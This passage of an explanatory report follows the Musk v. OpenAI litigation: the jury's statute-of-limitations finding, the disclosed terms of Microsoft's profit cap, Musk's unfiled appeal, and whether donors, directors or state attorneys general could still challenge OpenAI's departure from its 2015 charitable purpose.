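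Musk's charitable trust claim was too late if he knew, or should have known, of the alleged wrong before August 2021, three years before he sued. The cutoff for his unjust enrichment claim, which had a shorter time limit, was August 2022.

There was plenty of evidence that Musk had known by then. Altman sent him proposed terms for the capped-profit company in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. Musk asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the company. In September 2020 Musk publicly complained that OpenAI's exclusive licence of GPT-3 to Microsoft seemed "like the opposite of open".

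Musk said he learned the full extent of the change only in 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion. He argued that OpenAI had hidden how weak its profit cap was and how much it had moved out of the nonprofit. The judge had found in January that OpenAI transferred all of the nonprofit's employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property to the new company. She saw no evidence that Altman had told Musk about the transfer or the details of the cap.

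Her order also made those details public. The cap was "north of $250 billion" in total when OpenAI created the company. Microsoft could receive up to $20 billion on its first $1 billion, $12 billion on the next $2 billion, and $60 billion on the $10 billion it invested in 2023. Its returns were capped at 20 times the first investment and six times the later ones, not the 100 times that some accounts give. The $60 billion limit was due to grow by 20% a year from January 2025, so it would have doubled in about four years. This supports Musk's complaint that the cap was weak, but terms agreed in 2023 cannot show what he should have known by 2021.

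Both sides claimed more from the verdict than the jury had decided. Musk wrote that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly enriched themselves by stealing a charity, and that the only question was when. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said the jurors had recognised the suit as an after-the-fact contrivance. The jurors had answered only the question about time, and did not have to decide whether there had been a breach.

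### The appeal

Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict at once and dismissed both claims as untimely. She said she had been ready to dismiss them herself because there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding, according to Fortune (2026). Her formal order followed on 20 May.

Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He could not appeal immediately because his antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still pending, and a party must normally wait until the whole case is over. On 19 May he asked the judge for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. Mondaq reported after 10 August that she had not granted the request and Musk had not filed an appeal.

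Musk does not seem to have filed an appeal since. In a December 2026 report carried by The Standard, Reuters noted that the jury had rejected the case but did not mention an appeal. The Ninth Circuit appeal that International Business Times reported in the summer is in a different case, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.

An appeal would probably be about when Musk should have known of the change, not about the founding words. It may never happen, because in July the judge appointed a mediator to help the parties settle all their remaining disputes.

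### Who else could bring the question

The verdict did not decide whether Musk's gifts created a trust or, if they did, whether OpenAI breached it by forming the capped-profit company or by closing its models. Even a victory for Musk would have settled little about the present mission, because his two conditions came from the 2015 wording and neither is part of the sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity. The verdict also did not decide whether the October 2025 restructuring was lawful, because it concerned what Musk knew years earlier.

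Other early donors could try to use the January 2026 ruling, since the judge accepted that a donor can sue to enforce the terms of a gift. They would have to show that they attached their own conditions, and they would face the same timing problem. Another court could also disagree with her about donors' rights, because OpenAI cited several decisions that reached the opposite conclusion.

California law also lets a charity's current directors and officers sue over a breach of trust. OpenAI says the statute covers only charities incorporated in California, but Gonzalez Rogers thought it could apply to OpenAI, which is based there. A current member of the nonprofit's board could therefore raise the question, but a former director such as Musk could not do so under this law. Musk had also asked for permission to sue on behalf of California's attorney general but was refused.

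That leaves the attorneys general as the most likely people to bring a case. Some critics had already turned to them. Lessig signed Not For Private Gain's open letter to them less than two weeks after filing the former employees' brief. Fortune reported that the letter had also gone to the nonprofit's directors.

An article by academics in Down To Earth rightly argues that the verdict shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to keep a nonprofit to its purpose, but it goes too far in concluding that the courts have put off the larger question "indefinitely". The attorneys general were not parties to Musk's case, and a finding about what he knew does not prevent them from suing. Their choice to negotiate in 2025 is a greater obstacle. California's attorney general accepted the amended certificate then, and would find it awkward to argue now that OpenAI must return to the words of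 2015.
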